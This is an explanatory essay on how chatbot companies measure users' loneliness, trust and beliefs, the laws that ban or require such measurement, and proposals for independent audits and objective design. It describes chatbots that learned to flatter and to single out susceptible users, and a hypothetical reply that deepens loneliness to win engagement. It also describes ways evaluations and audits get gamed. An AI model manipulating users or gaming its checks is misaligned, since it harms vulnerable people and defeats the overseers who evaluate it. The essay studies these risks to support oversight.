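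The validation of the Claude ratings is also weaker than it sounds. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human rating, but a rater that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe", and the headline figures are based on the severe cases. The researchers advise against treating their rates as precise.

The share of rated Claude conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift toward personal conversations does not fully explain the increase. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started giving feedback. The researchers analyzed each conversation separately and could not follow the same users over time, which makes it harder to tell.

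### Grading the reply instead of the user

Before releasing a model, OpenAI also tests how it responds to people who seem dependent on it. AI graders check whether the model's replies break the company's rules on unhealthy attachment, according to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, a supplement to OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests. The score measures the model's behavior, so it can improve even if users remain just as dependent.

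OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and to test it. In one example of the desired behavior, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people, and ChatGPT warmly replies that it hopes to add to the good things people give the user, not replace those people. The test grades the reply without checking whether the user later calls a friend.

The automated test rated 97% of the updated model's replies to difficult conversations about emotional reliance as compliant, compared with 50% for the previous version. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. These figures have different baselines, which may explain the gap between them. But Goodhart's law would also lead us to expect a gap when the same rules shape both the training and the automated test. The clinicians' ratings were an imperfect standard too, since the clinicians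 agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies.

The improvement did not entirely last. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives scores for five models on a set of particularly hard conversations:

| Model | Replies about emotional reliance that broke no rules |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August 2025 | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 | 98.6% |
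| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | 94.5% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 78.5% |

The share of the Instant models' replies that broke the rules rose from 1.4% in October to 5.5% in November. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 anyway and promised to investigate.

GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the hard conversations but clearly better in trials of ordinary use by real users. The hard conversations are typically very long and contain bad replies from earlier models, so they test whether a model can recover from a situation that most users never reach. A company could make the same model look better or worse by reporting only one of the two results.

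OpenAI has since made the tests more realistic. For its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), it had AI models play distressed or dependent users who adapted their messages to the chatbot's replies. Graders checked every reply instead of only the last, which can reveal problems that build up slowly. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model did somewhat worse on emotional reliance than its predecessor, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and trials with real users showed no increase in bad replies.

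The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *GPT 5.5* that these tests check only whether the model broke a rule, when the important question is whether the reply helped or harmed the user. Tests with simulated users cannot show this, because simulated users have no real friendships that a chatbot could weaken. The tests are still useful, because a chatbot that tells people to depend on it is probably doing harm, and checking whether it broke a rule against that is much easier than measuring loneliness.

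Measurement and training remain closely linked in the latest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes building the company's rules for users under 18 into training. OpenAI trained the model not to engage in romantic roleplay with these users or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. It then tested the model on emotional reliance and five other subjects, and reported better results than for the previous model on all six. Anthropic found in 2026 that its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models had become worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm. It mostly fixed this by changing the standing instructions that Claude receives, and planned to address it in the training of later models.

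### Products that respond to one user's state

The rates and test scores describe groups of users or models, but OpenAI also acts on signs of distress in individual conversations. ChatGPT can transfer a sensitive conversation to a model that handles such subjects more safely. It also uses what OpenAI calls safety summaries to help it recognize a risk of suicide or violence that becomes clear only over time. Parents can receive safety notifications about their teenagers' use, and OpenAI has described plans to alert another person when a user may need support.

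These are the best-documented closed loops in a widely used chatbot, and their stated purpose is to protect users. In OpenAI's internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the safety summaries, so a company guided only by user preferences would have had no reason to add them.

A company with different aims could use a program that recognizes vulnerable people to transfer them to a more engaging model instead of a more careful one. It would need a new rule for choosing the model, but no new way of measuring vulnerability. OpenAI describes only transfers to the more careful model.

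### Wearables and workplaces

Chatbots get information about users from what they type or say to the chatbot. A patent application from Meta, the owner of Facebook, describes a device that would also listen to them during the rest of the day. The Hacker News (2026), a cybersecurity news site, reports that Meta filed the application in December 2025 and that it became public in July 2026. The system would work in four steps.

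1. Smart glasses, a phone, a watch, headphones or a home speaker record the user's speech, all day in some versions.
2. Software transcribes the speech, and an AI model infers emotions from the words, tone and pace, and from sounds such as sighs and laughs.
3. The system links each inference to the time, the place and what the user was doing.
4. It summarizes the user's emotional patterns over a day or a month, and cites the words behind each inference.

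The device could also use pupil size, blinking, screen time and the posts a user views or likes. In one example, it tells a user that they sigh most before bed and are happiest with friends. This is close to what phone studies of loneliness lack, because it connects how people sound with who they are with. The inferences may be wrong, though, since watches are poor at distinguishing stress from excitement.

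The application also describes a workout coach that eases off when users sound discouraged and may "admonish" them when they seem to be slacking. The coach would be a closed loop, but the three broadest claims cover the emotional analysis without it, and it appears only in narrower ones. 404 Media's *Meta Patents AI Device That Tracks Your Emotions* notes that Meta makes billions of dollars by targeting advertisements with its users' data. eWeek's *Meta Patent Describes AI Wearable That Could Track Emotions* reports that Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, warned that such technology could become another tool for profiling people. In response to the reports, a Meta spokesperson said the company might never develop the idea.

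Meta may be closer to building the hardware. Fortune (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the company is testing glasses that would record sound continuously and take frequent photos. This is second-hand evidence about a prototype, and recording someone's voice all day is only the first of the four steps.

Amazon's Halo wristband, launched in 2020, analyzed wearers' tone of voice and told them whether they sounded, for example, calm or frustrated. The wearer's phone analyzed the recordings and then deleted them, so Amazon did not need to collect the audio. A US senator still objected that the device was unusually intrusive. Amazon discontinued Halo in 2023 but did not cite privacy concerns as a reason.

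Employers have a more obvious use for such measurements, because they can reward or punish the people they measure. The Irish Times (2026) describes an early attempt associated with the office-space company WeWork, whose plans for tracking productivity never took off. A prototype gave high happiness scores to people who smiled uncomfortably. If an employer had tied pay to that score, workers would have had a reason to smile more even if they were no happier.

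Microsoft has since filed a patent for recording body language and facial expressions in meetings, Amazon for tracking emotions through the voice, and Nvidia for inferring emotions from audio. These filings show that several large companies are interested in the methods, but not that any employer uses them or that managers act on the results.

### Whether outsiders could detect hidden optimization

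The best-documented training in deployed products is for user approval and for replies that follow a company's rules. Hume AI, which makes voice models, comes closer to training on feelings. Contrary Research, an investment research publication, describes Hume's method as "reinforcement learning from human expression", which adjusts a model toward the qualities people prefer in a voice. Liking a voice is different from being less lonely, changing one's mind or trusting someone. A company that trained a product on estimates of loneliness, persuasion or trust could probably hide it for a long time.

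Outsiders could test a chatbot by posing as different users. They might create 200 accounts that mention being lonely and 200 that don't, then check whether the chatbot tries harder to keep the first group talking. A difference would be worrying whatever its cause, but it would not prove that the company measured loneliness. Chatbots trained only on simulated users' approval have learned to single out susceptible people without any such measure.

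Surveying real users would be even less conclusive. If a company tries a new version on 1% of its users, an outside researcher's panel of 10,000 users would include about 100 people who have it. Even if the researcher knew which 100, they could reliably detect a difference in loneliness only if it were at least about 0.28 standard deviations, nearly three times the effect of giving up AI assistants for two weeks. The company could detect much smaller differences because it can assign millions of people at random and knows who received which version.

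Internal documents would be the best evidence, because they could show that a loneliness or trust score was among the reward signals, or that managers used one to choose between versions. Outsiders rarely see such documents, though the Facebook Files were leaked and lawsuits can force companies to hand over records. A California court has combined cases about ChatGPT and mental health into a single proceeding, which may make more of OpenAI's decisions public.

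The public learned about the new reward signal in GPT-4o only because OpenAI described it. The flattery was obvious enough for OpenAI to recognize the problem within days of the release. The company had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. If the update had instead made people slightly more trusting or slightly lonelier, users might not have noticed, and OpenAI's tests might not have detected a change that needed explaining.

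## Laws that forbid, limit or require measurement

Several laws now affect who may measure loneliness, belief or trust, though no legislature has set out to keep them hard to measure. The European Union forbids employers and schools to infer emotions from people's bodies. Privacy laws allow companies to infer mental states under certain conditions. China and some American states require chatbot providers to look for signs of distress. Many of these rules depend on the kind of data a company uses, and fewer on what it does with the result.

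### Europe's ban on emotion recognition

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets the ban, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what it means.

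The Commission interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical or behavioral characteristics. This includes faces, voices, heartbeats and typing rhythm, but not the words a person types. If an employee writes "I'm fine, just tired", the ban prohibits the employer from using AI to infer sadness from the pauses between keystrokes, but not from the sentence itself.

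A court could reject the ban's limit to biometric data. The ban itself mentions only systems that "infer emotions", and the Commission takes the biometric condition from a definition elsewhere in the Act to make the two consistent. If the limit stands, the ban doesn't cover some of the most effective instruments, such as the reward model that predicted belief change from text. Employers who analyze text still have to comply with data-protection law.

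The Commission interprets "emotions" broadly, so loneliness is probably included, but physical states such as pain and fatigue are not. Software may record that a worker is smiling but may not infer that the worker is happy. The Commission also thinks the ban covers inferring intentions, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the wording seems to leave them out.

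The ban is narrow. A call center may not use voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but the ban does not stop it from tracking the anger of the customers they talk to. It may also analyze employees' voices for their own training, as long as the results never reach the personnel department or affect their careers. That condition makes the training use close to an audit measure, because the people who could reward or punish the worker do not receive the results.

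The Act makes exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and the Commission interprets them strictly. Medical use requires a certified medical device. An employer may measure anxiety in someone operating dangerous machinery, but may not use the data to judge that person's work. Employers still may not screen staff in general for burnout or depression, so even a well-meaning employer cannot use watches to find out whether a job is making people ill. The employer can still hand out an anonymous questionnaire, which is better suited to comparing groups.

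The reasons for the ban include the poor reliability of emotion recognition, its intrusiveness, and the power that employers and schools have over people. Better instruments would weaken the first reason but strengthen the other two, because an employer with an accurate reading of someone's feelings can do more with it.

### Emotion recognition elsewhere

Outside work and education, the AI Act generally allows emotion recognition from biometric data but classifies it as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must assess risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), AI companions that rely on language alone are not high-risk in themselves, but those that infer emotions from voice or video calls may be. heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* reports that the draft also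 classifies smartwatch software that detects feelings from heart rate as high-risk.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date. Since 2 August 2026, however, anyone using emotion recognition has had to inform the people exposed to it, according to the European Commission. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that such a notice does not make an otherwise illegal use legal.

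A separate prohibition covers manipulation, and it applies to text as well as to biometric data. It has three main elements:

- The AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behavior.
- This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A distorting effect is enough to satisfy the second element, so a regulator does not have to prove that the company wanted to distort anyone's behavior. Proving harm is harder. If a chatbot made ten million users lonelier by 0.05 standard deviations, the total harm might be serious, but a regulator would struggle to find one person whom the chatbot had significantly harmed. The Act also counts harm to groups, which might help, though the regulator would first have to detect the increase in loneliness.

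The Act also bans exploiting vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, but it does not list loneliness. A lonely 16-year-old has some protection because of age, but a lonely 45-year-old with a good job would probably have to rely on the general ban on manipulation.

### Inferred states under privacy law

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers inferences about identifiable people drawn from any kind of data, including text. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a system that the Act does not prohibit may still be illegal under the GDPR. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data because they assessed the candidate. A computed loneliness score is presumably personal data for the same reason, even if it is wrong.

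The GDPR protects a score more strongly if it reveals sensitive information, such as someone's health, political opinions or religious beliefs. Companies generally need explicit consent, or another narrow exception, to process such data. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that these protections also cover data that reveals sensitive information indirectly. The case concerned a Lithuanian law on publishing officials' declarations of interests, in which a partner's name could reveal an official's sexual orientation.

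| Inferred state | Extra protection under the GDPR? |
|---|---|
| Support for a political party or policy | Yes, as a political opinion |
| Depression | Yes, as health data |
| Loneliness | Unclear, since it is not an illness but can indicate poor mental health |
| Trust in a chatbot | Usually not |

The GDPR treats biometric data as sensitive only when someone uses it to identify a person, a condition the AI Act lacks. A pulse reading used to estimate mood is therefore biometric data under the Act, but gets extra protection under the GDPR only if it reveals something like the wearer's health. Without that protection, a company may not need consent, because it can rely on its "legitimate interests" unless the user's interests and rights outweigh them.

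The GDPR also bars a company that collects data for one purpose from using it for an incompatible one without new consent or a specific law that allows it. In general European law, this rule comes closest to stopping companies from using data collected to check for harm to optimize a product instead. Companies can weaken the rule by describing their purposes vaguely or asking for several consents at once, although the GDPR requires consent to be specific and freely given.

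The GDPR also leaves a larger gap, because it does not cover anonymous averages. A company must follow the law while it tests persuasion strategies on people to learn which works best. But the winning instruction, such as telling a chatbot to use facts and evidence, contains no personal data, so the company can then use it on everyone. Privacy law thus puts its strictest controls on personal information, which helped least in the persuasion experiments.

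In 2025 Italy's data-protection authority fined the company behind the AI companion Replika €5 million under the GDPR, finding that it had not identified a proper legal basis for processing users' data and had failed to check their ages. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that proposed amendments to the GDPR still had to go through the EU's legislative process.

The United States has no comparable federal law, but some states have laws that cover inferred information. Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, includes health information that a company derives from other data with an algorithm. Companies need consent to collect such information unless they need it to provide a service the consumer has requested. In 2025 Utah barred mental health chatbots from using what people type to choose or tailor advertisements. Utah's rule resembles the narrow replacement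 that Surden recommends, because the chatbot may detect that someone is lonely but the company may not use this to choose or tailor the ads they see.

### Neural data

Several American states have passed laws that extend their existing protections for sensitive or genetic data to neural data, which comes from measuring nervous system activity. The states differ in how they define neural data.

| State | In force since | What the definition covers |
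|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Brain and other nerves, if the data is meant for identifying people |
| California | January 2025 | Brain and other nerves, but nothing inferred from non-neural data |
| Montana | October 2025 | Brain and other nerves, but not physical effects such as breathing rate or pupil size |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Brain and spinal cord only |

A headband that records brain waves falls within most of these definitions. A watch probably falls outside them because it measures the pulse and not the nerves, even though nerves help control the heartbeat. The chat log is clearly outside. The laws therefore protect a signal that few companies collect and leave out signals that companies already have from hundreds of millions of people. Legislators have at least acted before brain-reading devices became common, as Surden advises, but they have defined the danger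 by the type of sensor, and someone who wants to know whether a user is lonely doesn't particularly need brain waves.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has a broader Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its member states adopted in November 2025. It covers mental privacy in general and extends to other bodily data from which a device can infer mental states. It calls for explicit consent and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity. The recommendation is not binding, so it protects people only where governments turn it into law.

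### China's duty to notice distress and dependence

China's measures on human-like interactive AI took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the measures exclude customer service, work assistants and services that answer factual questions, and probably do not apply to providers based abroad.

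The measures tell providers what to do when they discover that a user is in trouble:

- If a user's emotions become extreme, the chatbot must try to calm the user and encourage them to seek help.
- If a user clearly shows an intention to commit suicide, the provider must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.
- If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must display a reminder that AI is generating the conversation.

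These duties begin with a discovery, so a provider might hope to avoid them by not looking. The Cyberspace Administration of China's draft measures (2025) would have ruled this out by requiring providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence. The final text drops that sentence, but City-Yuwa's complete Japanese translation of it, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), includes duties to identify risks to users promptly and to be able to warn them about excessive dependence. Providers must also submit a safety assessment before launch and when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover how they recognize people in extreme situations. On the day the measures took effect, the state news agency Xinhua (2026) described them as requiring platforms to detect emotional distress.

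The measures also restrict what providers may do with this knowledge. Providers may not aim to replace users' social contact, control their psychology or induce dependence. They also may not train models on sensitive personal information from conversations without separate consent. The draft was stricter and would have required such consent for all conversation data. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but the authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service.

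Legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticize the measures for identifying vulnerable groups by a single standard and want mental condition added. A provider can check age once, but if it had to give special protection to people in poor mental health, it would have to keep estimating every user's mental health.

### Suicide protocols in New York and California

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires providers to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. Its definition of emotion recognition includes the analysis of text. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation".

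From July 2027, chatbot companies must report to California how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. The figure will be hard to interpret. Suppose 1,000 users of each of two chatbots express suicidal thoughts, and one company detects 900 of them while the other detects 300. The second company will report a third as many referrals and may look safer. To tell whether a low figure reflects fewer users at risk or poorer detection, the state would need to know how many cases each company missed.

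*价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) contrasts these laws with China's draft. According to Xin, American legislators let people decide for themselves how close to get to a chatbot and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, whereas Chinese regulators assume that users are vulnerable. The American approach requires less measurement. It also lets a company ignore users who are becoming dependent but are not in danger.

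### How a safety duty builds the instrument

To detect suicidal users, a company has to run a program over everyone's conversations, since nobody knows in advance who will need help. Once classifiers like OpenAI's are running, a company can look for loneliness by writing one more question for the language model.

A duty to detect users' states therefore provides most of what an optimizer needs. The measurements are inexpensive, frequent and specific to each user, and they go to a system that can respond. China's rule on dependence goes furthest, because the provider has to recognize a particular user's state in time to show that user a reminder. The rule itself creates a closed loop, although one intended to reduce dependence. A less scrupulous company could use the same estimate to identify users it can safely charge more.

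Suicidal planning, like unusual attachment to a chatbot, is so rare that most flags for it may be wrong, and a provider that acted on every flag would alarm many families needlessly. China's condition that the danger be clear and a human check should each prevent many of these false alarms, but the provider would miss more people who only hint at suicide.

One law can require a measurement that another forbids. A voice companion for students in Shanghai has to recognize extreme distress. If a university in Milan gave its students the same companion, inferring their distress from tone of voice would generally be illegal, though the program could apparently analyze a transcript. Chatbots used in New York must look for suicidal thoughts, but in August 2025 Illinois prohibited licensed therapists from letting AI detect their clients' emotions or mental states, in text or otherwise.

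### One companion app under these laws

Suppose a company sells a companion app that estimates each user's loneliness every evening from their messages and their watch's pulse and sleep data. In one version, two weeks of high scores alert a counselor, who offers to call. In another, the company uses the same scores to message users when they are loneliest, because that is when they are most likely to reply and keep chatting.

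| Law | Alerting a counselor | Timing messages |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on emotion recognition | Does not apply to ordinary customers | Does not apply to ordinary customers |
| EU ban on manipulation | Very unlikely to apply | Applies only if the technique is manipulative and significant harm is likely |
| GDPR | Legal with valid consent | Needs its own legal basis |
| State laws on neural data | Probably do not cover a pulse | Probably do not cover a pulse |
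| New York and California companion laws | Require a response to suicidal users, not lonely ones | Same duty, and no ban on the timing |
| Illinois therapy law | Could forbid it if the counselor is a licensed therapist | Probably does not apply |
| China's measures | Fits their purpose, with consent for sharing data outside the company | Illegal if the goal is to induce dependence |

The bans on particular measurements work badly here. The EU would probably prohibit a university from giving its students the first version, because monitoring students' well-being does not count as a medical reason. But a private company could sell the same students the second version without breaking that ban. The Illinois law similarly restrains therapists but not companies that only want longer conversations.

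Laws that consider purpose distinguish the two versions better. A user who agreed to let a counselor see the score has not agreed to let the company use it to time messages, so under the GDPR the company would need a separate justification. If the messages count as direct marketing, the user can also stop them by objecting. China's measures forbid the second version more directly, but only if the authorities can show that dependence was the goal. The company might reply that it was trying to comfort people when they most needed it, and the messages would look much the same with either goal.

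The company could also remove the watch. In Europe, the app would then no longer use biometric data, so the company would not have to tell users about emotion recognition or meet the high-risk duties for such systems that start in December 2027. The university could probably offer the app too. Only the GDPR and the ban on manipulation would still clearly restrict how the company used the score. The app would lose little, since the messages probably reveal more about loneliness than the pulse does.

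## Proposals for governing measurement, and the objections to them

Lawmakers who want to replace the lost protection have five main options. They can ban certain measurements, or allow them but forbid companies to feed the results back into a product. They can give an independent body control of audit measures, or make companies disclose what they train their systems to increase. They can also push developers to build systems that have no incentive to change a user's state.

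| Option | Messages timed to a user's loneliness | Replies chosen by predicted belief change | Long chats that make users lonelier by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the measurement | Stops them | Stops them | Continue unseen |
| Forbid closed loops | Stops them | Stops them | Continue, but the company can find out |
| Independent audit | Reveals them if users get lonelier | Reveals them only if the audit covers beliefs | Reveals them after a year or so |
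| Disclosure | Company must admit them or lie | Company must admit them or lie | Reveals the reward for long chats, not the loneliness |
| Leave the target out of the objective | Removes the reason for them | Removes the reason for them | Prevents only some of the harm |

### Banning a measurement

A ban would make it illegal to estimate a named state, such as loneliness, from any kind of data, including text. A company could no longer train a program to predict loneliness or use such predictions to decide when to send messages.

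The easiest way around a ban on predicting loneliness is to rename the score. A company could instead predict "interest in evening conversation", which might correlate closely with loneliness. To prove that it did, a regulator would have to compare the score with loneliness questionnaires from the same users, so enforcing the ban would itself require measuring loneliness.

A more serious objection is that systems can harm people by ignoring their mental states. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) describes a smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and restocks it. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and used to buy only a few small bags. The pantry orders more and larger bags because the owner always finishes the small ones. It predicts very well how much the owner will eat, but the owner wanted to eat less. To serve the owner, the pantry would have to infer from behavior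 what the owner really wants.

Kleinberg and colleagues also describe an audit of Facebook, which found that the news feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than posts by friends of the user's own race, although users said they valued both equally. The algorithm had learned this bias from scrolling alone. Friend suggestions showed no such pattern, probably because people choose friends more deliberately than they scroll.

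In the pantry example, the maker earns money only if the owner stays happy. A maker that took payments from a snack company could use the same insight into cravings to sell more snacks. The argument therefore supports measuring mental states when the company and the user want the same thing. A ban is easier to defend when they clearly don't, such as when a debt collector wants to estimate how frightened a debtor is.

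### Forbidding closed loops

Under this option, a company could estimate its users' loneliness and publish the results, but could not use them to train or adjust the product. The option would also rule out choosing replies with a reward model that scores them on belief change.

The rule would have the same gap as privacy law. A company could find the most effective instruction by testing instructions on paid volunteers, then use it on everyone without the system receiving any measurement of an ordinary customer. Closing this gap would mean restricting what companies may learn from research.

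The rule would also stop loops that help people. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), several platforms reported that a model's predictions of users' survey answers about particular items correlated with how long people stay with the service. Not every survey worked, and there was no clear public evidence. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* reports that Meta now uses survey answers to help rank short videos, and that people see more high-quality niche content as a result. Meta also cited more likes and shares, which are engagement metrics. Researchers writing for the Social Science Research Council describe working with Meta employees on a version of Facebook's feed that responds to feedback from people who opted in.

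Lawmakers could allow most of these projects by forbidding closed loops only for human states listed in the law. A company could then train on answers to "Were you glad to see this post?", which asks about a post, but not on answers to "How lonely were you this week?", which asks about a person. The law would still stop a company from training a chatbot to make people less lonely, and it would need an exception for referring suicidal users to a crisis line, which is also a closed loop.

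### Giving the audit to someone else

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a set of proposals for social media and other recommendation systems, would require platforms to keep some users on an older design for at least 12 months and compare them with everyone else. An independent third party would audit these experiments, and platforms would publish only aggregate, anonymized results. They would also have to measure and disclose harm to at-risk groups.

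An independent body could randomly select users of each version of a chatbot and send them a loneliness questionnaire. The company would never learn who answered or what they said, so it could not use the answers to time messages to lonely users. The public would still find out if the product was making people lonelier.

Keeping the names secret also prevents a chatbot company from making its chatbot behave better with the users the auditor is surveying. Volkswagen's engineers cheated on emissions tests in a similar way, with software that detected when a car was being tested and changed how the engine ran until the test was over.

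Averages can hide serious harm to a few people. If 1% of users become lonelier by a full standard deviation, the average rises by only 0.01 standard deviations, and detecting that takes about 160,000 answers per group. If the auditor could pick out the vulnerable users in advance, about 16 per group would be enough. This is a strong reason to report on at-risk groups separately, although the auditor needs sensitive information to identify them.

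The main objection is that a yearly audit is too slow. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering update within four days, but a subtler problem could continue for many months under a yearly audit. Publishing results sooner would help users, but it would also teach the company's staff more about how to change the score. Regulators could reduce this conflict by having the auditor warn the company immediately about severe harm and withhold everything else.

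### When staff close the loop by hand

An audit is useful only if someone acts on it. But once employees see that loneliness has risen and adjust the product until it falls, they have turned the audit measure into a target, even if no program ever receives the data.

The damage this does depends on how they respond. Suppose 70% of a company's new versions are harmless, and the audit passes 90% of harmless versions and 20% of harmful ones. A version that passes is then 91% likely to be harmless. If the company throws away every version that fails and develops another the same way, that figure stays at 91%. If staff instead study the audit and rework each failure until it passes, harmful versions may eventually pass as often as harmless ones, and a version that passes would be only 70% likely to be harmless, the same as before the audit. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*,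 a post on the AI Alignment Forum, uses this reasoning to argue that developers should use tests for misaligned AI to accept or reject a model, but never to train it.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a response to that post, objects that the line is less clear, because ordinary training objectives contain many quantities that correlate with alignment. Some are better used in training and others held in reserve, and what developers leave out of training determines what they can still measure. For loneliness, this suggests keeping at least one questionnaire that product staff never see.

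A regulator can also limit how much staff learn. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) study analysts who repeatedly check their work against the same reserved data and revise the work after each result. If the analysts have received k bits of information, they could have seen at most 2^k different sequences of results, so the chance that they draw a false conclusion from the data is at most 2^k times what it would have been without any feedback.

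A yearly pass-or-fail result reveals one bit. After ten years there are at most 1,024 possible histories of results, so a one-in-a-million risk of being misled becomes at most about one in a thousand. A monthly three-digit score reveals about 10 bits each time, or 120 bits a year, which makes the guarantee worthless.

This mathematics concerns chance features of one set of data. It does not help if the company finds a change that really alters people's answers, such as teaching users to describe themselves cheerfully, because that change would alter the answers in a fresh sample too. But scarce feedback makes such changes harder to find. With one verdict a year, staff can choose between this year's product and last year's. Choosing the better of two gains 0.56 standard deviations on average, once a year, while a program that uses a perfect measure to choose the best of 12 candidate replies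 gains an average of 1.63 on every reply.

Companies will try to get more feedback than this if they can. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few AI developers had privately tested several versions of their models on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of AI models, and could withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

The same practice could ruin a loneliness audit. Suppose a company submits 27 versions, all of which make users lonelier by 0.05 standard deviations, and the auditor surveys 6,400 users of each. By luck alone, the best-looking version would on average appear to make users lonelier by only about 0.025, and the company could publish that result. The auditor should therefore accept one version at a time and publish every result.

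With these limits, staff can still use the measurements to make changes by hand, but slowly and in public view. Companies should be free to withdraw a version that fails. If they repair it instead, the auditor should test the repaired version with a questionnaire that wasn't used to make the repair.

### Disclosing what a system is trained to raise

The Knight-Georgetown Institute also wants platforms to publish the data their systems use, the weight they give each signal, and the metrics they use to measure long-term value to users and to evaluate product teams. The product-team metrics would reveal incentives that a description of the software would miss, since a company can pay staff for increasing users' loneliness even if loneliness plays no part in the software.

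A company required to disclose what it optimizes for would have to make a false statement to hide it, although the requirement would not ban any kind of optimization. A former employee or a court could compare the statement with internal documents, and investors and regulators could act on any discrepancy.

Companies could comply with vague phrases such as "user value", and they may not know exactly what they are rewarding. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) gave three reward models identical replies to 127 questions and varied only the description of the user. All three models' scores changed. One favored replies to distressed, vulnerable users most, while another penalized them most. A developer using either model could truthfully say that distress was not part of the objective, even though it affected the scores.

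Companies also object that the weights are trade secrets. iSchools, an association of information schools, suggests reporting them in quartiles instead of exact figures. That would protect some secrets but could hide important changes. If the bands were 0–25%, 25–50% and so on, the public would see user ratings rise from 20% to 30% of the weight, the change that favored flattery in the earlier example, but would miss a larger rise from 26% to 49%.

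Outsiders therefore need evidence about results as well. The Knight-Georgetown Institute suggests external surveys of whether users regret their time on a platform. If a company says it pursues long-term value and its users increasingly regret using the product, either the statement is misleading or the company measures value poorly.

### Leaving the target out by design

Even if a developer doesn't reward a chatbot for making users lonely, the chatbot still has an incentive to do so if their loneliness helps it get something it is rewarded for. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to remove this indirect incentive.

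They call a state *delicate* if it is hard to say what the state should be and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. Their example is a person's political beliefs. Suppose a company rewards a chatbot for the minutes a user will spend chatting tomorrow. The chatbot's reply can affect those minutes in two ways:

- reply → how useful the user finds it → minutes tomorrow
- reply → how lonely the user becomes → minutes tomorrow

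Suppose a practical answer adds 4 minutes through usefulness and nothing through loneliness, while a reply hinting that the user's friends don't really care adds 1 minute through usefulness and 6 through loneliness. Ordinary training favors the hint, by 7 minutes to 4. Farquhar and colleagues would exclude the effect through loneliness by scoring each reply during training as if it left the user as lonely as some harmless default reply would. The hint then counts for only 1 minute, so training favors the practical answer.

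They demonstrate the method with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. When the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent takes the long way, though it still takes the short way if the person falls in for some other reason. A chatbot built like this could respond to a user who is already lonely, but would have no incentive to make anyone lonely.

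Removing the incentive does not remove side effects. Farquhar and colleagues treated readers' preferences as delicate in a simulated news service. Preferences then drifted more slowly but did not stop drifting, and there was no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat, because the simulation assumes that people grow more interested in whatever they see. The method is safe only if the state is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face pressure from many directions.

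Loneliness may well be less stable. If long conversations leave people less time for their friends, loneliness results from the minutes spent talking and doesn't add to them, so there is no path through loneliness to cut. In that case, a chatbot rewarded for minutes will keep making people lonelier.

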